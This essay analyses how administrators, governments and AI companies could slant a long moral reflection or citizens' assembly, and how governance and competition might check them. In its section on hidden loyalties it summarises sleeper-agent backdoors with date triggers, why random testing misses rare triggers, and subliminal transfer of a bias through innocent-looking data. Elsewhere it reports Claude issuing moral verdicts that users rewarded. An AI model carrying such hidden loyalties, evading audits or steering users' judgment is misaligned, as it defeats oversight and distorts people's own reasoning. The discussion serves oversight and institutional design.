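When a court voids a verdict, it can have a new jury hear the old evidence, but even a retrial isn't a completely fresh start. Alex Murdaugh's retrial is due to begin on April 5, 2027, more than four years after the first verdict, in a county about 80 miles away (ABC News, *Judge picks new location for Alex Murdaugh's double-murder retrial*, 2026). The judge moved it because of an "exceptional rate of juror disqualification" (Gallagher, Sayers and Rose, *Alex Murdaugh's retrial will be relocated*, 2026). She also ruled that the court could use Murdaugh's testimony from the first trial under certain conditions, so his decision to testify then can still affect the second trial.

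Rerunning a moral reflection would be harder because the reflection is meant to change its participants. If an administrator has spent three years leading them to believe that animals' suffering hardly matters, a court can annul their vote but can't restore their earlier beliefs. Telling them that the administrator manipulated them might help, but it might also push them too far the other way or lead them to reject good arguments that they first heard from the administrator.

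The state could instead recruit new participants by lot, as long as enough people remain outside the process. A small assembly would meet this condition, but a long reflection involving all of humanity would leave nobody to recruit. The state could keep a group in reserve during a short process, but over decades its members would age, hear what the others had concluded and perhaps resent being left out.

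Annulling a manipulated decision also raises a question of fairness that doesn't arise with juries. A jury's verdict applies to someone else, but participants in a reflection may have to live by its conclusion, and they may sincerely endorse the values they ended up with. If the state annulled their decision, they would then see this as overruling their considered judgment. But letting the decision stand would reward the administrator for manipulating them thoroughly enough to win their loyalty. It seems better to annul the decision but let the participants keep their views and argue for them in the new process, though some of the administrator's influence will survive.

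Reruns also give administrators a way to steer the outcome. Suppose a fair process would end in yes half the time, and a court will order one rerun if it finds misconduct. An administrator who wants a yes but gets a no can arrange for someone to discover a breach, which raises the overall chance of a yes to 75%. An administrator who wants a no can lower it to 25% in the same way. One available rerun therefore gives an administrator a steering power of 0.50, and three would give about 0.88.

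Criminal law limits this problem by banning retrials after an acquittal, which usually stops prosecutors from getting a second chance by spoiling a trial they have lost. Moral questions have no equivalent of an acquittal, so the state would need to replace the administrator before any rerun and investigate most carefully when a breach benefits the people who committed it.

Misconduct is much easier to remedy when it is caught early. The South Carolina Supreme Court mentions a federal case in which only one juror had seen outside information. The judge replaced that juror with an alternate and had the jury restart deliberations, and the verdict stood. A protected environment could do something similar if someone checked for improper contact every week to catch it before it affected the whole group.

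### How governments use citizens' assemblies

A government that only wants advice has less reason to tamper with participants, because it can set the agenda beforehand and choose which proposals to adopt afterwards. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows both methods. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after mass protests that began over fuel taxes. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020. The government set the target, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked members how to reach it in a spirit of social justice. This left them wide freedom over the means.

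A governance committee planned the sessions of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, and specialists helped members turn their ideas into detailed measures. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, concluded in *Co-construction in deliberative democracy* (2022) that this help was significant but left members free to make their own choices. Observers are well placed to notice open pressure, but because France held only one such convention, they are less able to tell what the same members would have proposed if a different committee had chosen the speakers.

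Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. The members made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a levy on large dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, and the law lowered the limit to two and a half hours.

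Even if the assembly is perfectly fair, a government can strongly steer the outcome by choosing which recommendations to adopt, and it can still truthfully say that every measure it adopted came from the citizens. Suppose the recommendations range from mild to radical along a bell curve. Adopting only the milder half makes the average adopted measure about 0.8 standard deviations milder than the average recommendation, and adopting only the more radical half shifts it equally far in the other direction.

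The Irish record is more mixed. Parliament chose the topics for the assembly of 2016–18, and the government appointed a judge to chair it. An advisory group of experts helped plan the programme and choose the speakers. The members recommended much freer access to abortion than the law allowed. Their advice led to a referendum in 2018, in which about two-thirds of voters supported lifting the constitutional ban. The same assembly voted by 89% to tax greenhouse gas emissions from farming, but the government left this out of its climate plan the following year.

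A government can also rewrite a recommendation while appearing to follow it. A later Irish assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support it, and about 74% of voters rejected the amendment in March 2024. They had many reasons, and it is unclear how they would have voted on the assembly's version.

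Among these examples, the government that most fully adopted participants' choices was in a one-party state. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (James Fishkin, Baogang He and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in Zeguo, a township in eastern China. In 2005, local officials had a list of 30 possible building projects and could afford only some of them. More than 200 randomly chosen residents spent a day discussing the list in small groups and questioning experts, and filled in confidential questionnaires before and after. Support for sewage treatment rose, and the local government then funded the residents' top choices.

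Officials had real reasons to listen, since they wanted to spend the money well and avoid complaints. But they had also chosen the list of projects, so residents could prefer a sewage plant to a road but could not put the Communist Party's rule on the questionnaire. When the questions are this narrow, officials can easily promise to accept the result because they can tolerate every possible answer. A state that promises in advance to obey a moral reflection may therefore have a strong incentive to keep dangerous questions out of it, and a high rate of adopting the results isn't good evidence that the process was free.

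Members have sometimes pushed back against the governments that convened them. The French convention did not recommend reviving the carbon tax increase that had provoked the protests, although many economists favour a carbon tax. Its members formed an association to follow up their proposals, and when they reconvened in early 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. An earlier Irish body, the Convention on the Constitution, had eight set topics and could add others. It chose to add economic and social rights, and 85% of its members voted to strengthen them in the constitution. The government did not put the proposal to a referendum.

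These members resisted the organisers' agenda and embarrassed ministers, but they couldn't make a government act. Their resistance also depended on things that a protected environment might remove. The French members could talk to journalists, and they had the right to meet again and form an association. A state that ran a more secluded environment would need to guarantee equivalent freedoms in law.

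### Would a long reflection need an illiberal state?

Unlike a citizens' assembly, which can meet while the rest of society carries on, a long reflection would have to stop some people from taking irreversible steps before it finished, which would probably require coercion. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib worry that this would make the project illiberal. They defend markets under democratic government as the best institutions for the far future, and their objection starts from economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. To prepare society for such a change, a reflection of that length would first have to prevent it. They ask whether this would require bans on space colonisation and AI development.

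Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, had made a broader version of this argument. He observes that many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all practically irreversible change would therefore mean controlling ordinary life everywhere for centuries, not just the few exceptional acts that could start a nuclear war. A body with that much control would effectively be a world government.

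Hanson also fears that such a regime might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal, and a small group might be able to veto any proposal to leave it. Suppose ten blocs must all agree to end the reflection, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is only about 11%. If habit lowers each bloc's chance of agreeing to 50%, the chance that all ten agree falls to about one in 1,000. Under this rule, an administrator could keep its job by persuading just one bloc to refuse.

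Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that the restrictions would make people worse at thinking. Christiano similarly fears that bad reasoning would go unpunished without competition. Ideas would then spread because they were fun to believe, signalled virtue or stigmatised unbelievers. Without growth, people would also compete over fixed resources, and they would look for moral arguments to support a conclusion they had already reached, that they deserved a larger share. This danger is particularly serious if the state runs the reflection, because it would probably also divide up the resources.

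Migration might keep governments in check, since people could move to societies that seemed better. But MacAskill has suggested limits to stop any one country from becoming too populous and dominating the rest. Larks points out that the United States and its allies may already be powerful enough for such limits to apply. If so, the most attractive destinations would have to turn people away. The reflection would then lose evidence about where people want to live, and people who disliked how their own government ran it would find it harder to leave.

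Defenders can answer part of this objection. In the online discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one commenter says there is little empirical evidence that societies without strong competition would commonly fall into permanent decline. Larks's examples, such as Japan's centuries of isolation and the spread of bad ideas in modern universities, are suggestive but not conclusive. Humans also lived for most of their history with very little technological change, so they may be able to cope with a slower world.

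The best reply to the charge of illiberalism is to restrict much less. A reflection could allow growth, invention and ordinary politics to continue, and prohibit only a few irreversible acts, such as permanently fixing one set of values into the AI systems that govern society. States already enforce similarly narrow prohibitions, such as those on nuclear materials, without controlling everything their citizens do. A shorter reflection would also help. Over five years, the economy would grow by only about 16% at 3% a year, but it would almost quadruple if AI raised growth to 30% a year.

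Hanson's strong answer to this is that reversibility depends on how hard a change is to undo. If a change counts as reversible whenever people could undo it with enough effort and coordination, very little short of extinction is irreversible. A stricter definition would count many more changes as irreversible, and the administrator would choose the definition. The narrow version also does nothing about the gradual drift that worries Hanson. Its defenders have to accept that the people who finish the reflection will have been shaped by all the changes it allowed.

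According to the reference entry *long reflection*, humanity is supposed to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards, but becoming safe may require irreversible decisions about global governance or human enhancement. Creating a state strong enough to enforce the reflection could be one of them. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections, separated powers and individual rights are valuable partly because they prevent any single institution from becoming dominant, and an enforcer with worldwide authority would weaken that protection.

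Goldstein and Salib also consider versions that need no enforcement. One is the reflection that liberal societies have already been doing for centuries through politics and markets, but then it isn't clear what the proposal adds. A superintelligent AI might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour, which would avoid the long pause. Society would then have to choose between being forced to obey the AI's conclusions and letting it argue for them like anyone else. They call the second option liberal, but doubt that the AI would persuade many people if its conclusions were very unfamiliar. That may be acceptable, because whoever controls the AI has less power over people who can refuse its moral advice.

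Whether a reflection is worth enforcing depends partly on what makes a life go well, which is one of the questions the reflection would be meant to answer. Goldstein and Salib don't think their case for liberal institutions relies much on moral progress, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even when those people are selfish. They concede that this is less reassuring if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure or friendship, since a rich society could then lock in the wrong values and keep pursuing them efficiently.

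A government that went ahead despite that uncertainty could at least reverse the veto, so that the restrictions lapsed every ten years unless all ten blocs agreed to renew them. Even if each bloc were 95% likely to want renewal, the chance of all ten agreeing would be only about 60%, so a permanent regime would be very unlikely. The rule would also let any bloc that expected to win the race for space end everyone else's reflection by voting no.

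## Environments run by an AI company

An AI company could run a protected environment itself. It already has the models that would screen messages and the staff who understand machine persuasion. A government that ran an environment would probably have to rent much of the technology from such a company. If Christiano is right that spotting manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it, few organisations outside the leading developers could screen the messages. A company could also start quickly, without waiting for a law.

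The resources that help an AI company run a protected environment also make it dangerous. The company can slant a reflection by altering the assistant that participants use to read the briefing, test their arguments and summarize the group's views. A ministry would have to work on the briefing, the moderators and the summary separately, and may leave witnesses each time.

Because that assistant talks to everyone, even a slight bias can decide the outcome. Suppose 101 participants are each equally likely to vote yes or no, and the assistant can move that chance to 55% or 45%. The side the company prefers wins about 84% of the time, which gives the company a steering power of about 0.69. With 1,001 participants, its steering power would be almost 1.

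### The few people who decide an assistant's character

An assistant's character is the set of dispositions that determine what it volunteers, when it objects and how it handles a moral dilemma. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill argues that people will hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, often on matters where they have no strong view and will happily be guided. The advisers will therefore have a lot of discretion, and a handful of companies currently decide how they use it. Wiblin suggests that only a handful of people inside those companies may be making that decision, and MacAskill agrees that only a few people make it even at the leading ones.

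MacAskill would like an AI assistant to help people with dilemmas reflect on their values, and to have some mild, widely shared concern for others, rather than be a purely obedient tool. He thinks it would be a mistake, at least for now, for an assistant to tell people that Kant's moral theory is true. He was responding to Wiblin, who had raised the worry that many people find moral nudging by an AI creepy and might refuse to use a model whose programmers had very different philosophical commitments from their own.

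This worry is more serious in a protected environment. "Helping people reflect" could mean asking a meat-eater to imagine life as a pig, or asking a vegetarian to imagine life as a struggling farmer. Both are fair questions, and whoever decides which one the assistant asks first has some control over what people conclude.

### What companies did with the public's answers

Companies have sometimes asked the public how their models should behave. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to collect rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The organisers wrote the opening statements and removed proposals they judged irrelevant, hateful or unworkable. They also merged similar proposals and reworded the rest for training.

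Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The model trained on the public's rules did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI model.

The exercise is weaker evidence that people can settle moral disputes this way, because the organisers kept only statements that had support across different groups of voters. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the organisers left both answers out. Anthropic later announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

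In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said at the outset that the results would not bind it. In its 2025 collective alignment project, more than 1,000 people ranked alternative answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, and changed the document in some places where people disagreed with it. OpenAI made the final decisions, and it declined other changes, including looser rules on political messages tailored to particular audiences. That refusal was probably wise, given what such messages can do.

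Meta has held community forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. In 2023, more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed, in small groups and with experts, how AI chatbots should treat their users. They filled in questionnaires before and after the discussions.

| Exercise | Who wrote the questions | Who chose the participants | Who edited the answers | Who decided what to adopt |
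|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers, though participants could add statements | A survey firm, following the organisers' criteria | The organisers | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's democratic inputs | OpenAI suggested them and the teams developed them | The teams | The teams | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Meta's community forums | Meta and Stanford | Stanford and its partners | Stanford analysed the questionnaires | Meta |

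Meta's arrangement gives an outside university real control over the method. But the starting question was based on the assumption that Meta would offer chatbots, just as officials in Zeguo took Communist Party rule for granted when they let residents choose between building projects. In 2025, the Stanford lab organised a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing an organiser makes it harder for one company to slant the questions in its favour, though it does little to counter interests that all the companies share.

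A company is entitled to ignore some of the advice it asks for on its product, but it needs to give up more control when it asks people what they ultimately value and then acts on the answer. It could hand the editing to an outside body and promise in advance to adopt every proposal that reaches a fixed level of support, within limits it has already published.

### Yudkowsky's constraints on programmers

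Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wanted programmers to give up all control of the result. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagined an AI that predicts what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. The programmers would write only the procedure for working out those wishes, which he called the initial dynamic.

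He set several constraints on how the programmers could write the procedure. It must leave room for moral growth, so they can't just write in the principles they hold today. They must not hijack humanity's destiny. They must also avoid giving people a motive to fight over the procedure, which everyone would have if whoever wrote it got to choose the future. Humanity has to stay in charge of its own destiny, so if people's extrapolated wishes rejected the scheme, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. He also didn't want humankind to spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently.

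He opposes giving programmers control because they may be badly wrong without knowing it. He says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice on what such an AI should do before reading it. Advisers then can't recommend putting themselves in charge of the world and have to propose a general policy instead.

He applies the idea to a hypothetical team of extraordinarily able al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice would keep even an atheist American Jew doing the same work from ruining that future, and suggests that they follow that advice themselves. If programmers on both sides did so, they might write much the same procedure despite their opposite moral views, and their steering power would be close to zero.

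This works only if the advice leaves the programmers little discretion. Somebody has to define "knew more", decide whose minds the AI should consult and say how much agreement is enough. A team that can preview the results could make whichever choices lead to a conclusion it likes. An AI company running a protected environment could respect the spirit of the constraints by publishing these choices before anyone starts reflecting, and by keeping its own moral principles out of the assistant. MacAskill's mildly benevolent assistant would already be in tension with the second measure, because the company would have to choose the benevolent aims.

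The constraints also depend on the programmers wanting to obey them. Yudkowsky appealed to their conscience and their fear of making a mistake, neither of which gives outsiders a way to check the code.

### Why flattery pays

An AI company can distort moral reflection even if it holds no moral view, because people like being told what to think. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic researchers wrote with outside colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Even the most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in some conversations Claude acted as a moral judge, calling people it had never met "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users what to do about those relationships without asking what they themselves valued.

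Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier ones higher. A company that trains its assistant on approval could therefore end up with one that gives moral verdicts, even if nobody there intended it.

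These ratings came only from users who chose to leave feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that many people may want to defer. Asking a trusted friend for a verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But an environment meant for reflection should not train its assistant on participants' ratings or pay its managers according to how long participants stay.

The answers to some questions could also directly affect the company's income. MacAskill points out that an assistant's behaviour affects whether people see AI systems as tools or as beings with moral status. If participants decided that AI systems deserve wages or the right to refuse work, a developer's costs might rise enormously. It would be reckless to let that developer supply the only assistant participants can consult about this.

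### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to favour a particular person or group. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), treat this as one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. They worry that a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps to build. In a protected environment, such a model could be impartial on nearly every question and biased only on the few that matter to the person or group it secretly favours.

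Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger better, which made the hidden behaviour harder to detect.

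Random testing would be unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million triggers the loyalty, an inspector who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding such a prompt. Reversing or removing the administrator's instructions, which works well for finding a slant in an AI mediator, wouldn't help here because the loyalty is in the model itself.

Inspectors are more likely to find a model's hidden aims if they have deeper access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Outside inspectors of a protected environment should therefore have the same access as the company's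 own engineers.

Even this access might not be enough to catch someone who expected an inspection. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers. A second model built on the same base showed a stronger preference for owls after training on those lists, which never mentioned owls. Someone could in principle use similarly innocent-looking data to pass on a loyalty.

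Giving an assistant moral aims can also make it harder to audit. MacAskill notes that if a company has deliberately given its model no moral agenda, any sign that the model is pushing one is a serious warning. If the model has official moral aims, the company may dismiss the same sign, assuming it probably trained the model to do that. He isn't sure how much this matters, and suspects that a model without aims might pick up worse ones by accident. The case for few official aims seems stronger for an assistant used in moral reflection than for other assistants, because a subtle push is the main danger there.

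### What Anthropic's trust can do after the listing

Some AI companies have set up bodies that can overrule their managers or investors. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the listing, describes how control is divided between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

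The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). It may not be able to use this majority to take control of the company whenever it likes, because it doesn't always have the final say over one of the four seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

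Suppose the trust wanted to replace all four of its directors because they had done nothing about a slanted assistant. It could replace three freely, but if the employees voted to keep the fourth, and that director sided with the three whom the founders elect, the founders' side would still have a four-to-three majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may be a useful check on careless trustees, but many employees would lose money if the company gave up a profitable product.

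An empty board seat can have the same effect. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the chief executive could break ties under the company's rules before the listing. The trust's three directors therefore could not outvote the other three.

The founders' special share disappears if the company that holds it includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trust's share has no expiry date, so its power should grow as founders leave.

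Even then, the trustees would have only indirect influence over the assistant. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise executives, who supervise the people who train Claude. A reflection could be over before the trustees had noticed a slant and changed the board. In October, the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. None of the four is known for work on persuasion or moral philosophy. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

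The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. The trust agreement was still not public in early October. Critics had complained about this secrecy since at least 2024, when *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under unpublished terms.

### The trouble with guardians nobody can dismiss

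Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn against the obvious remedy of making such a body impossible to overrule. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, they agreed on an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board announced that it would stop sales by its Israeli licensee. In 2022, Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, though the legal fight between Unilever and the directors went on for years. The board had cost Unilever's investors a great deal and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

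Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. The directors had clear legal power to dismiss him, but staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats as a result.

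Two companies are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's operated quietly under its arrangement for two decades. Fried and Reiter also concede that the alternative has a drawback. Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss its trustees, which protected investors but made the trustees less able to protect anyone else. Investors who can dismiss the guardians can protect their profits from an inconvenient moral conclusion, but if nobody can dismiss the guardians, they become an administrator accountable to no one.

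OpenAI has since given its overseers more specific powers. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can stop a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many people sit on both boards, which makes the foundation less independent, though the committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano became a director of the foundation in September 2026.

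The power to halt a release suits dangers that safety tests can detect, such as an assistant helping to build weapons. The committee might never hear about an assistant's slight bias on the moral status of animals. An oversight body for moral reflection would need its own inspectors and the right to suspend one assistant in one environment, so that it could act without a dispute over the whole company.

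### Reputation, competition and published rules

A company's defenders can reply that cheating would be foolish. Users who caught the company cheating would leave for rivals happy to take them, and they could use its own published rules to prove the violation.

Reputation does work against crude interference. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost immediately. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. The incident also confirms that very few people are needed to change what an assistant tells everyone. Users noticed this change because it was so clumsy, but most people in the shopping experiment failed to notice a subtler bias.

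The threat of losing customers also deters a company only as far as it has something to lose. Suppose a company slants an environment in its own favor, with a 5% chance of being caught, and getting caught would cost it $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the company comes out ahead on average if the slant is worth more than that. Persuading a whole society that AI systems can never deserve wages could be worth far more.

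Even when companies compete, participants in a protected environment may be unable or unwilling to switch assistants. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users protested. MacAskill read their complaints and concluded that they missed the model more as a friend than for its flattery. People who have spent years discussing their deepest beliefs with an assistant would probably be even slower to give it up. Rival companies also compete for users' approval, and *Who's in Charge?* found higher approval where assistants risked taking over people's judgment. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take any profitable opportunity that a more scrupulous company gives up.

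Published rules are the most useful part of the defence, because outsiders can test whether the model follows them. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. An inspector could ask Claude to assess the same complaint twice, once against Anthropic and once against a rival, and repeat this with hundreds of complaints. A consistent difference between the assessments would be evidence of a breach.

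Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, which covers its general-purpose models but exempts some specialised ones. A model built for a protected environment might well count as specialised. The company could address both problems by signing a contract with the participants that applies the published constitution to their assistant, freezes both the constitution and the model until the reflection ends, and lets any participant sue over a breach.

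## Many environments under separate administrators

A participant who sues an AI company over a slanted assistant may wait years for a judgment. If other protected environments existed, she could move to one with a different administrator. In the fullest version of this arrangement, a city, a church, a university and an AI company might each run an environment with its own agenda, briefings and moderators. People could move freely between environments, and each environment would publish its conclusions for outsiders to compare.

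Having many environments under separate administrators should weaken each administrator. One that leaves an option off its agenda can't stop a rival from discussing it, and newcomers may bring up the missing option. An administrator also has less influence over a decision that several environments make together. Suppose nine environments each answer yes or no, and the majority wins. One administrator has a steering power of 0.70 over its own environment, while the other eight environments are each equally likely to answer yes or no. Its environment decides the result only when the others split four to four, which happens about 27% of the time, so its steering power over the final decision is about 0.19.

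That calculation assumes that the nine environments are independent of one another. Nine administrators with the same aim could steer the result more reliably than one.

### When rivals reveal more

Economists have studied rivals who supply evidence to persuade the same person. In the earlier fishing example, participants put the chance that fish suffer at 30%, and an administrator could get them to stop fishing 60% of the time by commissioning a blurred study. A second administrator who wanted fishing to continue would order a further test whenever the blurred study raised the participants' estimate to 50%, which is just enough to make them stop. As long as any doubt remains, one of the two administrators gains from another test, so participants end up knowing the truth. They stop fishing only in the 30% of cases where fish do suffer.

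It doesn't matter which administrator holds which view. But if both want fishing to stop, neither has a reason to improve on the blurred study, and participants still stop 60% of the time. If both want it to continue, neither commissions anything.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general, and identified the condition under which competing suppliers reveal no less than they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, each supplier must be able to add any amount of detail to what the others reveal. An outcome then can't last if some supplier would prefer a more informative one, because that supplier can bring it about alone. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* that the guarantee can fail if suppliers randomise their strategies.

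Competing administrators may reveal less than a single one would when each controls evidence that nobody else can get. Suppose two administrators hold the only records of their own past mistakes. If both publish, public trust grows and each attracts 60 members. If neither does, each attracts 50. If only one publishes, it attracts 40 and its rival attracts 70. Each therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, provided the public doesn't treat silence as an admission, so neither publishes. A single owner of both environments would publish everything, because it would then have 120 members instead of 100. Letting rivals inspect one another's records would remove this problem.

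The results are more encouraging when suppliers want opposite things. Ravindran and Cui showed in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) that directly opposed suppliers typically reveal everything, however many there are. Wu and Ye found in a laboratory experiment (*Competition in Persuasion*) that two competing suppliers who revealed information publicly, one after the other, disclosed more in total than a single supplier did.

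Choosing an environment may mean relying on one supplier instead of hearing them all. Gradwohl and colleagues found that this can be an advantage. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and each expert has a 10% chance of being honest but otherwise always wants the policy adopted. A policymaker with only one expert decides correctly 55% of the time, and one who listens to two may do so only about 60% of the time. A policymaker who compares both experts' methods first, then consults just one, always decides correctly. Each expert gains from being the one consulted, so each offers slightly more information than the other until both offer all of it.

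This requires that people can judge the methods before they choose, and that experts keep to those methods afterwards. An administrator that could rewrite its briefing after members joined would break the second condition.

All these models also assume that people know what they want and lack only facts. This assumption fits a dispute about whether fish feel pain better than it fits someone who is still deciding how much a fish's pain matters. She can't yet tell which environment would serve her aims best, and the environment she picks may change those aims.

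### The same briefing for everyone

When AI companies compete, it also matters whether each may tailor its assistant to individual users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models rival providers that each want to influence what their users do. In this model, when providers can tailor their assistants, every user gets results close to those from an assistant that shares the user's aims, under a fairly weak condition on what the providers want. When each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, the same condition allows outcomes in which the assistants reveal almost nothing useful. A provider might withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though this hurts all users.

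Most protected environments would probably give all their members the same briefing. Private briefings make a lone administrator more persuasive, but participants who have real alternatives may be better off with them than with a common briefing. Private briefings would also make it much harder for outsiders to compare what different environments tell their members.

### Choosing the company of people who agree

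People who are free to move between environments may join others who already share their views. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly divided on whether to stop eating animals and must choose between two environments, each with a reputation for favouring one side. If 70% of each side join the environment reputed to favour their view and the rest join the other, each environment starts with a 70% majority for one answer. If the two environments later publish opposite conclusions, outsiders will have learned little about the question or about either administrator.

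Departures can widen the gap. If an environment starts with a 55% majority and loses 20% of its minority and 5% of its majority each year, the majority will reach 74% after five years without anyone changing their mind. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes and Population Loss* describes a similar process on the English Wikipedia, where editors who lost disputes became demotivated and left while the winners stayed, and the institution changed as a result. Its subtitle calls Wikipedia "the Last Good Place on the Internet", so departures can evidently improve a group if the right people leave, but in moral reflection nobody knows in advance who those people are.

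Similarly, MacAskill worries that people whose preferences conflict with the moral truth will avoid learning it. Goldstein and Salib reply that isolation is risky. A visionary who retreats to the desert to escape opposing arguments may die there, while one who preaches to others risks being persuaded by them. They expect moral progress if open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. But a protected environment could make isolation less risky, and a closed-minded group might then survive indefinitely, as Christiano fears.

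A lottery could at least separate the effects of sorting from the effects of the environments. Volunteers would start in a randomly assigned environment, stay there for a year, and then move as they liked. Suppose 500 people start in each of two environments, and 300 from the first eventually favour giving up meat, compared with 200 from the second. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce that 20-point gap, so the starting environment must have influenced people, even if many have since moved. But many people would reasonably refuse to let a lottery decide where they examine their religion, and the volunteers might be easier to influence than those who refused.

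### Competing to please

In the persuasion models, rivals supply better information because people want to decide correctly. If people want reassurance instead, rivals will compete to reassure them. Suppose an environment that exposes its members to unwelcome arguments loses 10% of them each year, and one that avoids such arguments loses 2%. Without new arrivals, the first will have 35% of its members left after ten years and the second 82%. An administrator whose budget depends on membership would notice the difference well before then. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their moral judgment, which suggests that the danger is real.

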